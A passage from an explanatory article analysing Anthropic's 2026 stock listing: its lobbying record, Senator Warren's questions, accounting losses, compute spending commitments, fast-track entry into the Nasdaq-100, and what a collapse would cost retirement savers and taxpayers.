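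Knowing what Anthropic lobbied for in private would help distinguish these explanations, because a company can support strict rules in public while asking legislators to soften them. On federal disclosure forms, companies list the bills they lobbied on but not what they asked for. The leaked draft is therefore unusually valuable evidence, and it counts against Anthropic. Amodei insists that the company has always advocated the same things in private as in public. Anthropic could support that claim by publishing every amendment and draft it sends to legislators.

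A second test is whether Anthropic will support rules that hurt it more than its competitors. Amodei now promises to back laws based on his November proposals, including waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement and a power to delay or block unsafe releases. A waiting period would especially hurt Anthropic if it is ahead in automating AI research, because it would have to stop first while its rivals caught up.

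Supporting a bill takes little commitment if it has no chance of passing, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would test him on harder questions than SB 53 did. Both would give the government much more power over Anthropic than the October draft would, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that neither would override stronger state laws. Anthropic could reasonably object to some of the details. But if it again asks Congress to require the government to win in court before stopping a release, the critics will have a much stronger case.

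## Who bears the loss if Anthropic fails

If Anthropic failed, its founders, employees, private backers and suppliers would lose far more than ordinary savers would. But on 21 December 2026 it will join a major share index, and many people will then own a little of it through their retirement savings without having chosen to. Senator Elizabeth Warren and the protesters at Nasdaq object to shifting this risk from private investors to the public. They also fear that taxpayers will have to rescue the AI industry if it collapses.

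### Warren's questions

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, first made this argument about OpenAI. In November 2025 she asked two White House officials whether they planned to support AI companies with public money. She described a familiar pattern in which companies borrow heavily, make risky bets and "then demand a taxpayer bailout" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In a January 2026 letter, after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a government "backstop", she accused the company of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay for its failures (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026).

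On 27 October, the day after Anthropic published its S-1, she wrote to Dario Amodei. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) reports that she asked whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' abilities and how the money from the listing would affect the risks. She also asked about spending that Anthropic can't cancel and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it.

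The question about customers is the most useful one for investors. A technology company can invest in an AI developer and then buy its products, which raises the developer's revenue even though no outsider has paid for anything. Investors need to know how much revenue would remain if the investments stopped.

Warren wanted answers by 3 November. It is unclear whether she got them, and the listing went ahead. She seems to have asked less of regulators than Scherer did when he called on the SEC to block the sale. She wrote to the company, and at a hearing in June she had looked to Congress to act. Common Dreams' *Critics Warn of Potential Threat to 'Entire Financial System'* (2026) reported that by listing day she was warning of a danger to the whole financial system. Democrats will control the new Congress in January, so she may well become the committee's chair, which would make her questions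 much harder to ignore.

### How a loss can be five times revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of this loss involved no spending, so it threatens the company's survival less than an equal loss from spending would. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of financing instruments, such as notes that investors can exchange for shares.

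Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion and can take 100 million shares instead of repayment. At $100 each, the shares are worth as much as the loan. If the price rises to $300, the shares the company owes are worth $30 billion. Accounting rules can require it to record the extra $20 billion as a loss, even though it has paid no one.

A loss of this kind grows as the company does better. It doesn't use up any cash, but it still matters to the other shareholders, because the investor gets $30 billion of stock for $10 billion, leaving them with a smaller part of the company.

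Excluding the $72.4 billion, Anthropic lost about $8.3 billion, roughly half its revenue. Some of that loss probably wasn't cash either, since companies also count shares given to employees and wear on equipment as costs. This may help explain why Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the same half-year.

The same accounting probably explains much of the $13 billion loss that Ortutay and Condon reported for the first half of 2025. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) reported that revenue has since grown fourteenfold, which would mean it was only about $1.2 billion in that half.

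### The bills for computing power

Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious worry than its loss. It has agreed to spend $895 billion, and at least $582 billion of that can't be cancelled. It owes this money to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft for computing power. Scherer calls these obligations debts in practice, because Anthropic must pay them whether or not it can afford to. They don't appear on its balance sheet, and he thought the total could pass a trillion dollars by the end of the year.

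Reports of Anthropic's cash before the listing range from $96 billion to $131 billion, probably because they use different dates or count short-term investments differently. Adding the $117.6 billion from the share sales brings the total to $214 billion to $249 billion, about two-fifths of the commitments it can't cancel. The rest has to come from future customers or investors.

Scherer doubts there will be enough customers. He cites a study in which the share of Americans using AI at work fell from 46% to 33% between the summers of 2025 and 2026. He also argues that competitors with similar models will keep prices down, and that Anthropic's growth nearly stopped over the summer. Blake thought the growth rate had held up.

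Both can be right about the summer. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than in the whole first half and twelve times the figure a year earlier. But revenue could be just as far above 2025's if sales had jumped by June and then stayed flat until September. Monthly figures would show whether sales kept growing over the summer. The quarter's revenue does show that businesses were spending a great deal on Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there is little demand for it.

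Scherer is also close to the campaign against the listing. He co-wrote an October report on the AI bubble for the Open Markets Institute and the education fund of Americans for Financial Reform, one of the petition's sponsors. His figures come from Anthropic's filing, so this connection is no reason to doubt them.

If Anthropic couldn't pay its bills, its shareholders would lose their money first, and its suppliers would claim what was left of the company. The suppliers might prefer to renegotiate, since they could recover more from a customer that pays half its bill than from a bankrupt one. Amazon and Google would lose money both as suppliers and as owners of stakes worth about $316 billion. Many savers own Amazon and Google shares, so they were exposed to Anthropic's fortunes well before it listed.

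### How savers come to own the shares

Many workers put part of each pay cheque into a retirement account and never pick a share. The money often goes into an index fund, which holds the companies on a published list in proportion to their weights. When the list's publisher adds a company, the fund has to buy its shares, whatever the fund's managers think of the price.

The Nasdaq-100 is a list of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. New companies used to wait months to join. Earlier in 2026, ahead of SpaceX's listing, Nasdaq cut the wait to 15 trading days, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). On 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join before trading opens on 21 December. The shares will have traded for 21 days by then, and Anthropic won't yet have published any quarterly results as a listed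 company.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the funds to geese force-fed to make foie gras. His complaint about the shorter wait is a good one, because waiting longer gives the price time to settle and lets investors see how a company performs once it is public. Nasdaq also has a business reason to shorten the wait, since companies pay to list on its exchange and some have switched to it for a place in the index.

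The case for the quick rule is that an index is supposed to represent the market, and leaving out one of the world's largest companies for a year makes it less accurate. Savers would also miss any gains that year. But index funds exist to spread risk, and missing one company for some months costs them little on average.

Nobody has given a date for Anthropic to join the S&P 500, which far more retirement money follows. The index has long required companies to have traded for a year and made a profit over the latest four quarters. If it keeps those rules, Anthropic can't join before November 2027. Funds that cover the whole American stock market usually add very large newcomers within weeks, so some savers probably already own Anthropic shares through them.

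### What a collapse would cost a saver

A fund's loss from one company is the company's weight in the fund multiplied by the percentage fall in its shares. If a company is 2% of an index and its shares halve, a fund that tracks the index loses 1%.

Anthropic's weight in the Nasdaq-100 is not yet public, but estimates of how much index funds will buy give a rough idea of it. More than $800 billion tracks the index. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) attributes about $4.5 billion of the expected buying to one fund, Invesco QQQ. Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026) cites a lower total estimate of $4.6 billion from Bloomberg Intelligence, while Parekh cites one of more than $12 billion from JPMorgan.

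| Expected buying | Implied weight | Fund's loss if Anthropic's shares halve | Loss on $100,000 of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | 0.58% | 0.29% | $290 |
| $6 billion | 0.75% | 0.38% | $375 |
| $12 billion | 1.5% | 0.75% | $750 |

These weights are low for such a valuable company, probably because few of its shares trade freely so far. They should rise as more shares begin to trade freely.

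James Inniss, the protester who feared for pension funds, was talking about the whole AI bubble, where the losses are much larger. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost 47.5% of its value and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund lost $11,600 on paper in those six weeks, even though Anthropic wasn't in the index. Not all of that loss was due to AI, but it is about fifteen times the worst figure in the table. Keeping Anthropic private would have done very little to protect that saver.

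Who bears the loss also depends on the type of pension. In an individual retirement account, the saver takes the whole loss. A traditional public pension promises a fixed income, so if the fund runs short, the government that employed the workers usually has to contribute more, and taxpayers or newer employees pay. Suppose public pension funds, which hold about $6.1 trillion in total, had 1% of that in Anthropic. If the shares halved, the funds would lose about $30 billion, or 0.5% of their assets, which would hurt but would not take away anyone's pension.

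### The share price since the listing

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that American share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and the next day the shares fell along with the rest of the industry.

| Date | Share price | Compared with the $83 offering price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
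| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| Lowest point that week | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |

The low probably came on 25 November, when the shares fell about 8% before recovering by the close. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports a 15.9% rise on 30 November. Amodei published his second essay on slowing AI development that day, and Anthropic announced its pause on releasing new advanced models, so the news at least didn't drive investors away.

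MarketWatch valued Anthropic at $1.58 trillion on 3 December, which implies about 13.1 billion shares. The lowest estimates on listing day used 16.9 billion shares, which would make the company worth about $2.05 trillion. The difference is close to the size of Amazon's and Google's stakes, so MarketWatch probably counted only the publicly traded class of shares.

Traders who know the index rules can buy shares before index funds have to, then sell to the funds at a higher price. Nobody can say how much of the rally came from this. If the funds spend $6 billion at $121.04 a share and the price then returns to $83, they will lose almost $1.9 billion.

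### Whether taxpayers would have to pay

A fall in share prices doesn't usually lead to a bailout. Inniss compared the AI bubble to the property crisis of 2008, but banks needed rescuing then because they had borrowed so much that one failure could bring down others. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, shareholders lost trillions of dollars and the government didn't rescue the internet companies. Shareholders have no right to get their money back, so their losses don't necessarily spread to others.

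Anthropic's share sale made a bailout less likely than borrowing the same amount would have. The campaigners wanted to stop the sale and prevent bailouts, but stopping the sale might have led Anthropic to rely more on debt.

The danger comes from the $582 billion in spending commitments that Anthropic can't cancel. Suppliers and their partners borrow to build data centres because they expect customers like Anthropic to pay. If several AI companies stopped paying at once, lenders could get into trouble, and the government might step in to protect them. Wide share ownership could add to the pressure on the government to act, since politicians find it harder to ignore a crash that hits millions of retirement accounts.

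Anthropic is not known to have asked for a bailout, and Warren's best evidence of such a request comes from OpenAI. The no-bailout promise that the petition's sponsors wanted would be easy to break in a crisis. Limiting how much banks can lend against AI companies' contracts would probably protect taxpayers better.

### What the public gains from the listing

Anthropic now has to publish audited annual accounts and quarterly results, and investors can sue if its prospectus misled them. Scherer could describe the spending commitments in such detail only because the listing forced Anthropic to disclose them. While the company was private, savers exposed to it through Amazon and Google knew much less.

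Ordinary investors can also share in the gains, though they invested later. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) notes that Anthropic reached a value of nearly a trillion dollars with private funding. At the 3 December price, investors from the spring funding round had more than doubled their money, buyers in the offering had made 46%, and those who bought at the first trade had made 9%.

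The early backers risked $141 billion for those gains, and they would have lost most of it if Anthropic had failed before it listed. They also didn't pass that risk to the public in November. About 98% of the shares in the offering were new, and the founders sold the other 2%. Investors who bought in the offering got less than 7% of the company, so if Anthropic collapsed now, roughly nine-tenths of the loss would still fall on the founders, employees, Amazon, Google and other private backers.

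That share will shrink in 2027 as the lock-ups end. As insiders sell, more shares will trade freely, Anthropic's weight in the index will probably rise, and index funds will have to buy more. Some of the shares that founders and employees sell will end up in the retirement accounts of people who never decided to buy them.
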